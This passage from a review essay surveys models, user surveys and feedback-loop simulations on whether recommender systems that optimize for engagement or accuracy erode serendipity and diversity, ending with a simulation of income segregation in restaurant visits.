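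In a related pattern that Knight calls straddling, the platform plays a good item until the listener is sick of it, then plays a mediocre one just often enough to confirm that it is mediocre. The platform never learns that the listener would have enjoyed the good item again after a break from it.

Knight found that listeners can be better off if the platform's predictions are somewhat wrong. If each predicted rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, hip-hop would outscore disco about once in 400 picks, too rarely for anyone to learn to like it. With a standard deviation of 2, it would win about a quarter of the time, so the listener would get used to hip-hop and get a rest from disco. With much more error, the choice would be close to random, and the listener would hear a lot of music they'd never like. Welfare therefore peaks at a moderate level of error. Knight supported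 the mathematical proofs with 1,000 simulated trials, and the benefit of error was more apparent with three or more items.

Error helps in this model because it compensates for a short horizon or a wrong theory of taste, so a platform with neither problem would not need it. *A Taste for Variety* (2024) supports this in a more general setting. If an action gives less pleasure the more often someone takes it, then the best long-run plan, under natural ways of adding up pleasure over time, is to rotate between actions in a regular cycle. A far-sighted optimizer would therefore deliberately stop recommending disco from time to time. Knight recommends longer evaluation periods, models that track familiarity, and deliberate exploration. Exploration should work better than making predictions worse, since it can focus on music the listener has a reasonable chance of coming to love.

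In the model, a platform can predict well and still serve its listeners badly, but there is no evidence yet that real platforms do so for this reason. Knight's simulated listeners hear only what the curator plays, whereas real listeners also discover music through friends, films and cafés. The hip-hop story supports the point about slow appreciation but weakens the case against algorithms in particular. Human gatekeepers resisted hip-hop for years, and it grew anyway because people could hear it elsewhere. Knight also points to superhero films, none of which took more than $700 million worldwide in 2025. That fits his account of staleness, but the films may also have got worse.

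Di Matteo and Sacco (2026) raise a different worry in *The Shrinking Sweet Spot*, which models musical taste as something a listener learns. Each encounter with music shifts the balance between the comfort of the familiar and the reward of the new. In their simulation, algorithmic curation suppresses the diversity of listening once its strength passes a sharp threshold. Listeners with more cultural capital (roughly, musical knowledge and experience) are less affected. When curation and pressure to conform are both strong, the music on offer also becomes more uniform.

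The two models differ most on whether listeners would notice a problem. Knight's listeners get bored, so a survey about boredom could detect the harm. Di Matteo and Sacco's listeners adapt to a poorer environment and come to prefer what it offers. Di Matteo and Sacco conclude that people's choices cannot reliably show whether a cultural market serves them well. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because listeners could be content whether the harm is serious or absent. Di Matteo and Sacco compare their predictions with the music markets of Italy, Brazil, South Korea and the United Kingdom, but four countries are too few to separate the effect of curation from other differences between them.

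People may also have fairly stable tastes they have not discovered yet. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models people as learning their own preferences from what they consume. A platform that decides what they encounter, and in which combinations, can therefore speed up or slow down this learning. Someone who has never heard jazz has no reason to search for it, even if they would love it. Chance finds are especially valuable to such a person because they correct a mistake about their tastes that the person does not know about.

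Repetition can also make people like things more, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. In simulations in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), engagement was highest when the recommender strongly favoured the items with the highest predicted appeal, and the gain from doing so was larger when the mere-exposure effect was stronger. If real users behave like this, rising engagement may partly reflect that the system has accustomed them to its suggestions, and the platform would not get the warning that Knight's bored listeners eventually provide.

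### Variety from a better objective

Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* that much of the conflict between accuracy and variety comes from a badly chosen measure of accuracy. Standard measures add up the value of every item on the list, but people usually use only the best one or two.

In an example adapted from Harald Steck, a researcher at Netflix, a viewer wants romance on 70 per cent of evenings and action on the other 30 per cent. Any romance film has a higher expected value than any action film, so a system that maximizes the total value of ten recommendations shows ten romances. The viewer then finds nothing to watch on the 30 per cent of evenings when they want action.

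Now suppose the system maximizes the expected value of the best film on the list. Peng and colleagues assume that the values of films in the genre the viewer wants follow an exponential distribution, in which most films are mediocre and a few are very good. In suitable units, the first film from that genre adds 1 to the expected value of the best one, the second adds 1/2, and the tenth adds 1/10. A tenth romance is therefore worth 0.7 × 1/10 = 0.07, while a first action film is worth 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Swapping films until no swap helps gives seven romances and three action films, and the expected value of the best film is about 15 per cent higher than with ten romances. The system recommends action films because the viewer might want one tonight, although diversity is not a separate goal.

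The right amount of variety depends on how much the films within a genre differ in value. For long lists, Peng and colleagues' formulas give romance about 60 per cent of the places if values are spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, and 70 per cent if they follow an exponential distribution. With one heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few films are far better than the rest, romance gets 84 per cent. Searching further within the favourite genre remains worthwhile in that case because the next romance might be the best film the viewer has ever seen.

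This exception matters for serendipity because people remember a few finds for years and forget most others. If the great finds are spread in the same way across all genres, the best list has less variety. If they are mostly in unfamiliar genres, the heavy-tail result does not apply, and the best list would presumably explore more.

Popularity can be a poor guide to how much space a category deserves. Peng and colleagues point out that grocery shops stock many more kinds of ice cream than milk, although more people want milk. If each kind of milk satisfies 90 per cent of people who want milk, but each kind of ice cream satisfies only 20 per cent of people who want ice cream, their formula gives about ten ice creams for every milk in a large display, however popular milk is. By the same logic, a recommender should offer more choices in genres where people are picky.

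Peng and colleagues make a strong case against blaming optimization as such, but they explain variety, not serendipity. The seven-to-three list hedges between two interests that the system has already identified. If the system estimates a 1 per cent chance that a listener wants jazz, jazz will get only about 1 per cent of the places under the exponential assumption, even if a few good introductions would raise that chance to 20 per cent. The argument is also weaker when people consume everything the system picks, such as every song in a music stream, because there is less reason to hedge. Peng and colleagues caution that their result does not make uniform lists desirable in such cases, because they left out other reasons for variety.

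A company can also add an omitted value to the objective. Li and Tuzhilin (2026) did this with curiosity in *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* They based their measure on the psychological theory that people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. The measure uses how far an item is from what the viewer knows, how much the viewer knows about similar items, and how large a gap the viewer is used to. Suppose two documentaries are equally far from a viewer's overall taste, but the viewer has seen several films on the first one's subject and none on the second's. Only the first is likely to make the viewer curious, because people need some knowledge of a subject to notice a gap in it.

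The measure matched people's own reports of curiosity better than existing alternatives did. In a live experiment on a large Asian video platform, adding it to the recommender raised clicks, views and time spent compared with the system already in use, and the company kept it. So including an omitted value does not always reduce engagement. The old system was evidently not getting as much engagement as it could, so the trade-off in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem did not yet apply.

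Curiosity is only a partial substitute for serendipity. It requires some existing knowledge, so a recommender that rewards curiosity is more likely to deepen a taste than to introduce a completely unfamiliar one. Li and Tuzhilin also note that marketers already exploit curiosity by leaving the key fact out of headlines. People click on such headlines and often regret it, so higher engagement does not show that viewers found what they watched enriching.

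### When engagement misreports what people want

The ten-slot example assumed that engagement measures part of what users value and omits the rest. Engagement can also rise when users are worse off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

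In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a deliberate side, and the deliberate side's judgement counts as what the user really wants. Three properties of the content matter. Its value is what an average item is worth to the deliberate side. Its span is how long the deliberate side wants to continue. Its moreishness, p, is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive side, in which case the user goes on to the next item regardless. Once the deliberate side has had enough, the user consumes p/(1 − p) further items on average, and each one costs them whatever else they could have done with the time:

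session length = wanted items + unwanted items

benefit to the user = wanted items × (value − cost of time) − unwanted items × cost of time

Suppose an item's value is 1.5, the cost of time is 1 and the user wants ten items.

| Content | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Better (value 1.6, longer span) | 11 | 0 | 11 | 6.6 |
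| Somewhat moreish (p = 0.5) | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4.0 |
| Very moreish (p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1.0 |

A platform that looks only at session length cannot distinguish the second row from the third, although the user is better off in one and worse off in the other. It would prefer the fourth row. If it increased moreishness further, sessions would lengthen until they averaged 15 items and the benefit to the user was zero. Beyond that point the user would quit, and the platform's engagement data, which had only risen, would not explain why. Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the platform is trying to make users happy, so the model does not depend on greed.

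They prove that when maximizing engagement leaves users worse off than they could have been, the engagement-maximizing content must either be more moreish than the content that is best for users, or have a longer span and a lower value. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

The second possibility matters particularly for serendipity because a good find can end a session. Someone who discovers a video about foraging may close the app and go out to look for mushrooms, whereas a string of pleasant but forgettable clips would have kept them watching. Moreishness raises a different problem. The hope of a surprise may be part of what keeps people scrolling, so a feed could become very good at keeping up that hope while providing little serendipity.

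Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing users' benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. They recommend using surveys to find out whether this is true of a given platform. If people report less satisfaction after longer sessions, the platform should rely less on engagement.

There is some evidence that ranking by engagement can favour content with bad effects. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a reverse-chronological feed. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. People may not want that effect, but the finding does not show that they regretted reading the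 posts. A ranking could also amplify hostility without reducing pleasant surprises.

### When theory predicts erosion

Theory predicts that optimization will erode serendipity when a serendipitous item gets less engagement than the safe item it replaces, and the company never measures enough later engagement from it to make up the difference. Stronger optimization should erode more serendipity. None of the models can predict how large the loss will be in a real product.

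A short-video feed could easily meet these conditions. Suppose it scores each clip separately by predicted watch time and plays the clips one after another, and its operator judges changes by two-week tests. Viewers see nearly everything the feed picks, so there is little reason for the hedging that Peng and colleagues describe. If an unfamiliar subject takes months to appreciate, the benefit comes after the test ends. If a wonderful clip prompts the viewer to leave and do something else, the feed records a short session.

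A film service is in a better position if its subscribers choose one title from a screen and it judges its ranking by how many renew a year later. It then has good reason to show films for several moods, and it benefits if a surprising film persuades someone to stay. But it may still neglect genres that its data wrongly suggest a subscriber would dislike, unless it deliberately explores them.

Route planners are different because a longer horizon does not help. An interesting street does not make later journeys faster, so a planner that minimizes travel time does not favour it, however long the horizon. The planner does not avoid such streets either, so a traveller will still pass through a market if it is on the fastest route.

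## Surveys on whether users value serendipity

Researchers have mostly studied whether people value serendipity by asking them about things a system has already recommended to them. In these surveys, people tend to be more satisfied with recommendations that pleasantly surprise them. It is harder to tell how much of that satisfaction comes from the surprise rather than from the item suiting them, and harder still to tell whether they would put up with more bad suggestions to get more surprises.

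### Pleasant surprises on a shopping app

For *How Serendipity Improves User Satisfaction with Recommendations* (2019), Chen, Yang and colleagues surveyed users of Taobao's mobile app in December 2017 and January 2018. Just over 3,000 people took part, and 2,348 gave usable answers. Each person saw one recommended product, with its picture, description and price, and rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement about serendipity was "The item recommended to me is a pleasant surprise". Chinese has an everyday word for a pleasant surprise, so the researchers could ask about it directly. The average answer was 2.73, a little below the midpoint.

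They then fitted a path model, a set of linked regressions. Each coefficient shows how many standard deviations one answer rises when another rises by one standard deviation and the other predictors stay the same. "Timeliness" means the item came at the right moment. The values in the last column of the table come from multiplying the coefficients along each route to satisfaction, such as the one from relevance through pleasant surprise, and adding the products.

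| Quality of the item | Link to pleasant surprise | Direct link to satisfaction | Total link to satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeliness | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Novelty | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Unexpectedness | 0.23 | none | 0.07 |

Pleasant surprise had a coefficient of 0.31 for satisfaction, slightly higher than the direct coefficients for timeliness and relevance. A shopper who agreed that the item was a pleasant surprise would be about half a point more satisfied on the scale than one who disagreed, if their other answers were the same. For intention to buy, pleasant surprise had a direct coefficient of 0.16, compared with 0.23 each for relevance and timeliness.

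However, unexpectedness contributed very little. Its total link to satisfaction was about a fifth as strong as that of relevance. These surprises seem to have pleased shoppers mostly because the product suited them and came at a good time. Someone whose kettle broke that morning may be delighted to see a kettle in the app, but a system could produce that delight by optimizing only for relevance and timing.

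Chen and colleagues call the links causal, which is too strong. Each respondent gave all nine answers in one sitting, and a shopper who loves a product may agree with every positive statement about it. The phrase "pleasant surprise" also includes pleasure, so a correlation with satisfaction is to be expected.

The survey also contained an experiment, which is better evidence. The researchers randomly assigned each person a product from one of four algorithms. One picked the product with the most clicks. The other three were versions of collaborative filtering: one aimed at relevance, one at novelty (by looking outside the categories the user had clicked), and one at serendipity (by adding the order in which people click things). The table gives average ranks among all 2,348 answers, so 1,175 is average and a higher number means a higher rating. The last column shows how many people went back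 to the item later that day.

| Algorithm's aim | Relevance | Unexpectedness | Pleasant surprise | Satisfaction | Went back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 1,048 | 1,301 | 1,062 | 1,013 | 0% |
| Relevance | 1,169 | 1,178 | 1,143 | 1,155 | 1.0% |
| Novelty | 1,130 | 1,102 | 1,183 | 1,184 | 6.1% |
| Serendipity | 1,346 | 1,122 | 1,306 | 1,340 | over 17% |

People clearly liked the serendipity algorithm best, but they also found its products more relevant than those from the relevance algorithm, and no more unexpected. The experiment therefore shows that people preferred a better recommender, but cannot show that they preferred a more surprising one. The popularity algorithm's products were the most unexpected, and people liked them least. A product can be unexpected simply because it is irrelevant, such as nappies advertised to someone without children.

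Return visits are the only behaviour the study measured. Chen and colleagues hesitate to attribute them to the recommendations because some came hours later. Random assignment makes it likely that the algorithm caused the difference, but relevance and timing could explain it as easily as surprise.

### Which shoppers feel it most

Wang, Chen and Yang (2020), in *The Impacts of Item Features and User Characteristics on Users’ Perceived Serendipity*, analysed the 11,383 Taobao answers on which Kang and colleagues later tested language models. The survey used the same statement, began on the same day and ran until March 2018, so the two samples probably overlap, and the second should not count as independent confirmation of the first.

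Curiosity made the largest difference. The more curious half of users, as measured by a ten-question psychological test, rated their item 2.99 on average for pleasant surprise, compared with 2.33 for the less curious half, a gap of nearly half a standard deviation. More conscientious people averaged 2.83 and less conscientious people 2.51, men averaged 2.79 and women 2.59, and users over 40 gave higher scores than younger ones. Part of the curiosity gap may come from people who give high answers to every question.

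Curious people reported more pleasant surprises, but other people may value them nearly as much. In the 2019 analysis, curiosity only slightly strengthened the link between pleasant surprise and satisfaction, with an interaction coefficient of 0.04. Chen and colleagues also report that the serendipity algorithm outranked the relevance algorithm on satisfaction in both groups. The gap in average rank was statistically significant among the more curious (91) and narrowly missed significance among the less curious (65). These results are weak support for their suggestion that companies should adjust the amount of serendipity to each user's curiosity.

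Wang and colleagues also found that less popular items were more likely to feel serendipitous, as most designers of serendipity algorithms assume. Items from categories the shopper had looked at recently were also more likely to feel serendipitous, contrary to what many of those designers assume. The differences were small, and one measure, the item's average distance in the catalogue from everything the shopper had clicked, suggested the opposite of this second finding. Still, the finding fits the kettle example better than the idea that people want to be shown new kinds of things. *How do item features and user characteristics affect users’ perceptions*, a later analysis of these answers alongside a survey about films, found that some patterns held in both surveys and others in only one.

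### Eight kinds of serendipitous film

That film survey, unlike the shopping study, separated the benefit of enjoying an item from that of coming to like a wider range of things. For *Investigating Serendipity in Recommender Systems Based on Real User Feedback* (2018), Kotkov, Konstan and colleagues emailed 2,305 active MovieLens users. They asked each user about up to five films they had recently rated at least 3.5 stars out of 5, choosing the least popular because users were more likely to have discovered those on the site. They got complete answers from 475 people about 2,146 films.

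The eight variants come from combining two kinds of novelty with four kinds of unexpectedness. A film was novel if the user first heard of it from MovieLens, or if MovieLens influenced the decision to watch it. It was unexpected if the user had not expected to enjoy it, would not normally have discovered it on their own, found it different from their usual films, or was surprised that MovieLens picked it. Every film counted as relevant because the user had rated it highly.

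For each variant, Kotkov and colleagues tested whether people agreed more strongly that a film had broadened their preferences, and that they were glad they had watched it, if the film fit that variant. The table converts their coefficients into odds ratios. A value of 2 means that the odds of a higher answer were twice as large for films that fit the variant as for films that did not.

| What was unexpected | Heard of it from MovieLens: broadened | Heard of it from MovieLens: glad | MovieLens influenced choice: broadened | MovieLens influenced choice: glad |
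|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not expect to enjoy it | 2.7 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Would not have found it alone | 4.4 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Different from usual films | 4.9 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Surprised that MovieLens picked it | 5.0 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 1.3 |

All of the eight variants except the one with the 1.9 figure had a statistically significant association with broader preferences. None of the differences in gladness was significant. When Kotkov and colleagues looked at all the films people had not expected to enjoy, novel or not, the odds of being gladder were about 60 per cent lower.

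Serendipity may well bring a modest gain in satisfaction as well as broader taste, since six of the eight gladness ratios are above 1. Such a gain would have been hard to detect. People had already given all these films at least 3.5 stars and were glad to have watched most of them, so serendipitous films had little room to do better. Some variants also covered as few as 63 films, and the threshold for significance was very strict.

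The result on broader preferences is also weaker than it looks, but for a different reason. Saying that you liked a film that differed from your usual ones is almost the same as saying that it broadened your preferences. Kotkov and colleagues did not check whether these users went on to watch a wider range of films, which would have been much better evidence of a change in taste.

The survey suggests that ordinary recommenders can produce a fair amount of serendipity. MovieLens had encouraged people to watch 437 of the films, and up to 69 per cent of those fitted at least one of the eight variants of serendipity. Having eight variants gave films many ways to qualify, however, and only 14 per cent fitted the rarest one. Films with higher predicted ratings were more likely to be serendipitous, which Kotkov and colleagues take as a hint that systems optimized for accuracy help people find such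 films. But the link may largely result from how serendipity was defined, because a film could count only if MovieLens had introduced it or influenced the choice, and MovieLens promotes films with high predicted ratings.

Kotkov later came to doubt the definition behind the eight variants, arguing in a 2023 post about work with Alan Medlar and Dorota Głowacka that it does not match the dictionary meaning of "serendipity". Under their "generalised serendipity", an item is serendipitous if it helps the user achieve a goal other than the ones they had when they opened the system, even if the item is neither new nor unexpected. For example, someone looking for a comedy to watch might notice a familiar film set in Lisbon and realize where to go on holiday.

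This definition is very broad, but it exposes a weakness in the surveys. Satisfaction questions tend to measure how well an item met the need the user had in mind. The viewer of the Lisbon film wanted a comedy, so they might report low satisfaction with the recommendation even if they got more from it than they would have from anything else on the screen.

### Restaurants and outings

Following up a suggestion takes more effort in a city than on a screen. Smets, Vannieuwenhuyze and Ballon (2021), in *Serendipity in the city*, used an annual survey that 1,641 residents of Flanders and Brussels answered in March and April 2020. Half answered questions about websites and apps that recommend restaurants and bars, the other half about ones that recommend activities. People who never used such services skipped these questions. The rest said how often the recommendations suited them, were new to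 them, were of the same kind, and pleasantly surprised them. They also said how satisfied they were and how often they went to the places or took part in the activities.

Relevance was again the best predictor of pleasant surprise, with a coefficient of 0.48 for restaurants and 0.41 for activities. Novelty was second, at 0.25 and 0.31. Variety was almost unrelated to pleasant surprise for restaurants and had a weak negative link with it for activities. Smets and colleagues warn against reading much into the variety result, because existing services may offer so little variety that people found the question abstract.

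Here relevance explains most of the apparent connection between serendipity and satisfaction. The two had a simple correlation of 0.46 in both groups. When Smets and colleagues controlled for relevance, novelty and variety, the coefficient for pleasant surprise was 0.13, while that for relevance was 0.44 for restaurants and 0.53 for activities. People who often got suitable suggestions were both more often surprised and more satisfied. This adjustment arguably understates the role of serendipity, since a suggestion has to suit you before it can surprise you pleasantly. Still, if a designer already aims for relevance, surprise seems to add fairly little to satisfaction.

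The results for following up were different. Pleasant surprise predicted how often people said they went, with a coefficient of 0.23 for restaurants and 0.39 for activities, where it was the strongest predictor, ahead of relevance at 0.24. Satisfaction did not predict following up after accounting for the other answers. If this is right, a service that judges itself by satisfaction surveys could miss an effect of serendipity on what people do.

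One reason to be cautious about this result is that the answers describe remembered habits, which nobody checked against real visits. The question about following up also came directly after the one about pleasant surprise and used the same "how often" scale, whereas the satisfaction question came much earlier and used another scale. These differences alone could make following up look more closely linked to surprise and less closely linked to satisfaction. In the paper's appendix, the activities group's questions about satisfaction and suitability refer to "restaurants or bars". This may be an error in the appendix, but if respondents saw that wording, relevance and satisfaction had little chance of predicting which activities they took part in, and the 0.39 is probably too high.

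### Enjoying a find and wanting a riskier system

The three surveys asked about different experiences, a problem that Binst and Smets see throughout this research. A larger problem is that none of the surveys required people to give anything up for a surprise. Taobao users rated a free suggestion, MovieLens users looked back on films they had liked, and the Belgians described services as they were. Their answers can show that people value a serendipitous item once they have found it. They don't show whether people want a system that takes more risks to find such items, because that system could also fail more often.

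Suppose people rate safe suggestions 3.5 out of 5 on average, and riskier ones 4.5 when they succeed and 2 when they fail. The riskier suggestions have a higher average rating only if more than 60 per cent of them succeed. A survey that covers only the successes, as the MovieLens one did, would show an average of 4.5 for risky suggestions and 3.5 for safe ones, even if nine out of ten risky suggestions failed.

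Risky suggestions would need to work only 30 per cent of the time if each success also led to later enjoyment worth another 2.5 points, such as from finding a new favourite director. Chen and colleagues asked for immediate reactions, so they could not have measured this later enjoyment. The surveys could therefore make serendipity look either more or less valuable than it is.

Kotkov and colleagues describe a small 2012 experiment by Zhang and others that tests the trade-off more directly. In it, 21 people tried two music recommenders. They gave lower ratings to the suggestions from the one designed for serendipity, but most of them preferred to use it. They accepted worse suggestions on average in return for something else, though 21 people are far too few to rely on.

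By contrast, a 2014 study of film recommendations by Ekstrand and others, which Chen and colleagues cite, found that people tended to be less satisfied with lists they said had more films they "would not have thought to consider". Smets and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar items can reduce people's trust in a system. The question's wording may also matter, since people may have had good reason not to consider some of those films.

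The consequences of a bad recommendation could also explain some of the disagreement. A listener can skip a bad song in seconds, but a bad film can take up an evening, and a bad restaurant costs money as well. Somebody could sensibly want riskier suggestions from a music app than from a restaurant app, so researchers would learn little about either preference from a single survey question about whether people like surprises.

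Asking people how much risk they want would help, but they may not know. In experiments on talking to strangers, people have underestimated how much they will enjoy it, and they could make the same mistake about unfamiliar music. They could also overestimate their interest and ask for adventurous recommendations that they then ignore. A better test would give people both versions of a recommender for several weeks each, including its failures, and then let them choose which to keep.

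## Simulations of recommenders that retrain on their own effects

A trial of several weeks is too short to show what a recommender's feedback loop does over several years, when small effects can add up through hundreds of rounds of retraining. Offline tests can't show this either, because they use past choices, which stay the same whatever the new system suggests.

Researchers therefore simulate the process. They write rules for how users choose, let a recommender make suggestions, record the choices, retrain the recommender on them and repeat. They can run the same population with and without a recommender, which nobody can do with a real city. But the results depend on the rules, and in several of these studies a rule about users explains much of the result.

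### Popularity that feeds on itself

Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, began with a market of two products, white and black. Left alone, each customer buys white with probability p. The shop recommends whichever product has sold more, and the customer accepts the recommendation with probability r:

chance of buying white when white is ahead = p × (1 − r) + r

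chance of buying white when black is ahead = p × (1 − r)

Suppose p is 0.7 and r is 0.5. If white takes a lasting lead, its market share settles at 85 per cent. If black takes an early lead by chance and keeps it, white's share settles at 35 per cent, although customers left alone would have bought white 70 per cent of the time. White ends up ahead in about 73 per cent of runs.

They then simulated 50 customers choosing among 50 products, with recommendations from collaborative filtering. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every product sells equally well and approaches 1 when one product takes all the sales.

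| Recommender | Gini coefficient of sales | Different products bought per person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 1.67 |
| Standard collaborative filtering | 0.81 | 1.47 |
| Version that plays down popular products | 0.74 | 1.83 |

With the second recommender, individual diversity rose while aggregate diversity fell slightly. Customers discovered new products, but often the same ones others had already bought. This could explain why people credit recommenders with widening their tastes even when sales become more concentrated.

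The result reverses when the baseline is a list of the five bestsellers. That list produced a Gini coefficient of 0.85, so replacing it with either recommender would have spread sales more widely. The result also depends on how strongly recommendations influence customers' choices. When recommendations only made customers aware of a product, without making them more inclined to pick it, the Gini coefficient changed by about 1 per cent, rising with the standard recommender and falling with the other.

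People with similar tastes should end up with similar things, so becoming more alike isn't necessarily harmful. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) tested whether recommenders make users more alike than their tastes justify. They gave each of 100 simulated users a fixed value for every item, and compared the users' choices with those they would have made under a perfect recommender. When they trained a recommender only once, similar users became a little too alike and then recovered. When they retrained it after every round, users became more and more alike without getting more value from what they consumed. The users who got the least value were generally those who had become most like their nearest neighbour.

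Chaney and colleagues make an assumption that probably makes recommenders look less useful than they are. Before choosing, a simulated user already knows on average 98 per cent of an item's value, so a recommender adds almost nothing to what they know and can easily distract them. Real people know far less about a film they have never heard of. In a preliminary test, the researchers also found that weighting the training data to correct for past recommendations made users less alike and better off. Some of the harm may therefore come from retraining without such a correction, which engineers can fix.

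### People who narrow themselves

A simulation also needs a rule for how people choose without a recommender, and people may not explore much without one. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, assume that trying one item teaches a user about similar ones. A viewer who enjoys an action film expects to enjoy others, and so keeps watching them. A viewer who dislikes it may also keep watching action films out of caution, because they can predict roughly how poor the next one will be but are much less sure how good or bad a documentary would be.

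In one of Aridor and colleagues' examples, a viewer initially expects every film to be worth 0, and the first one they watch turns out to be worth −0.5. The viewer then expects −0.25 from a similar film and −0.125 from a distant one, but is more uncertain about the distant one. A viewer who doesn't mind risk picks the distant film, while a sufficiently risk-averse viewer picks the similar film despite its lower expected value.

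In simulations where each user chose 20 items out of 200, users without recommendations stuck to an increasingly narrow range. Users with recommendations learned which unfamiliar items were good, so they explored more widely. But much of that information was the same for everybody, so their choices also became more alike.

Aridor and colleagues gave their recommender perfect knowledge of how much people in general value each item, and they never retrained it. Their model therefore shows how a well-informed recommender can help cautious people, but it leaves out the feedback loop. It also gives a reason not to treat variety as a benefit in itself. Among users who had no recommender and didn't mind risk, those with the most varied consumption tended to enjoy it less, because they kept moving on after disappointments.

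In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening with eight recommenders, retrained monthly on the resulting choices. They varied the adoption rate, the probability that a user picks from the recommender's list. By the end, users with higher adoption rates generally spread their consumption more evenly, clearly on Last.fm and only mildly on Amazon. Yet within each run, individual diversity fell month after month. They conclude that the gain in individual diversity is illusory.

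That conclusion is too strong. Individual diversity fell at every adoption rate tested, including zero, so the simulated users narrowed even without a recommender. This is unsurprising, because the rule for unaided choices draws 40 per cent of a user's options from the most popular items and another 40 per cent from the items that user already consumes most. Comparing adoption rates gives better evidence of what recommenders do, and for individual diversity the comparison mostly favours them.

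However, their measure of individual diversity is a Gini coefficient across the items a person has already consumed, so someone who divides their time equally between two artists scores as more varied than someone who plays fifty but has a favourite. For one algorithm on Last.fm, Barlacchi and colleagues found that listeners were mostly spreading their attention across artists they already knew. On Amazon, aggregate diversity usually fell as adoption rose. With the same algorithm, purchases of coffee, the most popular item, were 36 per cent higher at 80 per cent adoption than at 20 per cent, while purchases of electrical outlets were 86 per cent lower.

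Most of these studies use older algorithms, but Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested generative recommenders in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* These systems produce a code for the next item piece by piece instead of scoring each item in the catalogue. Language models simulated 5,000 shoppers for office products and 20,000 for toys through 15 rounds of retraining. The generative systems generally kept each shopper's recommendations broader than two older systems did, and shoppers became alike more slowly. Larger models preserved access to niche products better. But the codes the generative systems produced still became more concentrated over time.

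The simulated shoppers had to pick one item from the list in every round, so the simulation could not show shoppers getting bored and going elsewhere. A language model is also a doubtful substitute for a shopper on this question, because such models only weakly predicted which products had pleasantly surprised real Taobao users.

### New places in New York

Recommending a restaurant or bar can change whom people meet as well as what they consume. Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo (2026), in *The urban impact of AI*, simulated recommendations of places to visit, using check-ins that 1,083 New Yorkers made on the app Foursquare in 2012 and 2013. They trained each recommender on the first 210 days, then simulated the remaining three months or so, retraining it weekly.

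For each trip, the simulation keeps the kind of place the person really visited, such as a bar, but chooses again which one they go to. With a probability equal to the adoption rate, the person picks from the recommender's list of places within a realistic distance. Otherwise, they return to a familiar place or explore, following a standard model of how people move around cities.

Every recommender made individuals spread their visits more evenly. With MultiVAE, a deep learning system, the average individual Gini coefficient fell from about 0.2 with no adoption to 0.09 with full adoption, but the citywide coefficient rose by 47 per cent to 0.7 as visits concentrated on fewer places. Unlike the others, ItemKNN, which recommends places similar to those a person already visits, reduced citywide concentration, by about 7 per cent, and made each person's visits only slightly more even. A repeat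 of the study with data from Tokyo gave similar results.

Mauro and colleagues explain the contrast by looking at where people went for the first time. The most popular tenth of places accounted for 33 per cent of the links between people and places in the training data, and 57 per cent of the links from first-time visits under MultiVAE. The shift is large, though a comparison with first-time visits by people choosing for themselves would have been fairer.

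This pattern's effect on serendipity is unclear. Someone who goes to a famous jazz club for the first time may love it, even if many others have been there. But the more famous the club, the more likely they would have gone without a recommendation, like the interviewee who would have watched *Avatar* anyway. The system might therefore increase novelty a lot but serendipity only a little.

Most of the recommenders also increased the number of other people with whom a typical person shared a place. Mauro and colleagues count two people as sharing a place if both visited it during the same period of the simulation, even on different days, so the increase may not mean more chance meetings. They describe the exercise as a what-if analysis, which is the right way to read it.

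### Three years of eating out in four American cities

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, built a more realistic simulation to study how recommendations affect mixing between income groups. They used phone location data from October 2016 to March 2017 for Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. In each metropolitan area they simulated 4,000 residents (8,000 in Chicago), drawn equally from four income groups based on the typical income of their home neighbourhood.

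Residents keep their real schedules, which repeat every six months, and the simulation changes only where they eat. For each food trip, the recommender lists up to 20 places within reach that still have room that week, and the resident picks one, favouring those with higher scores. Weng and colleagues retrained the recommender every week on the previous four months of visits, for about three simulated years. They left the real visits of everyone else in the data unchanged, so a resident who picks a new restaurant shares it with its usual customers.

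The study measures experienced segregation, which is how unevenly a person's time in shared places spreads across social groups. For each place, Weng and colleagues calculate what share of all visitors' time comes from each income group. They average these shares over the places a person visits, weighted by the time the person spends there, to get the person's exposure to each group. Then:

segregation = ⅔ × (sum over the four groups of |exposure to the group − ¼|)

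The result is 0 for even exposure and 1 for exposure to a single group. Suppose a woman spends 60 per cent of her restaurant time at a diner where the four groups account for 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent of the time visitors spend there, and 40 per cent at a food hall where each group accounts for 25 per cent. Her exposures are 40, 28, 19 and 13 per cent, and her segregation is 0.24. If an app learns that she prefers the diner and sends her there every time, her segregation rises to 0.40.

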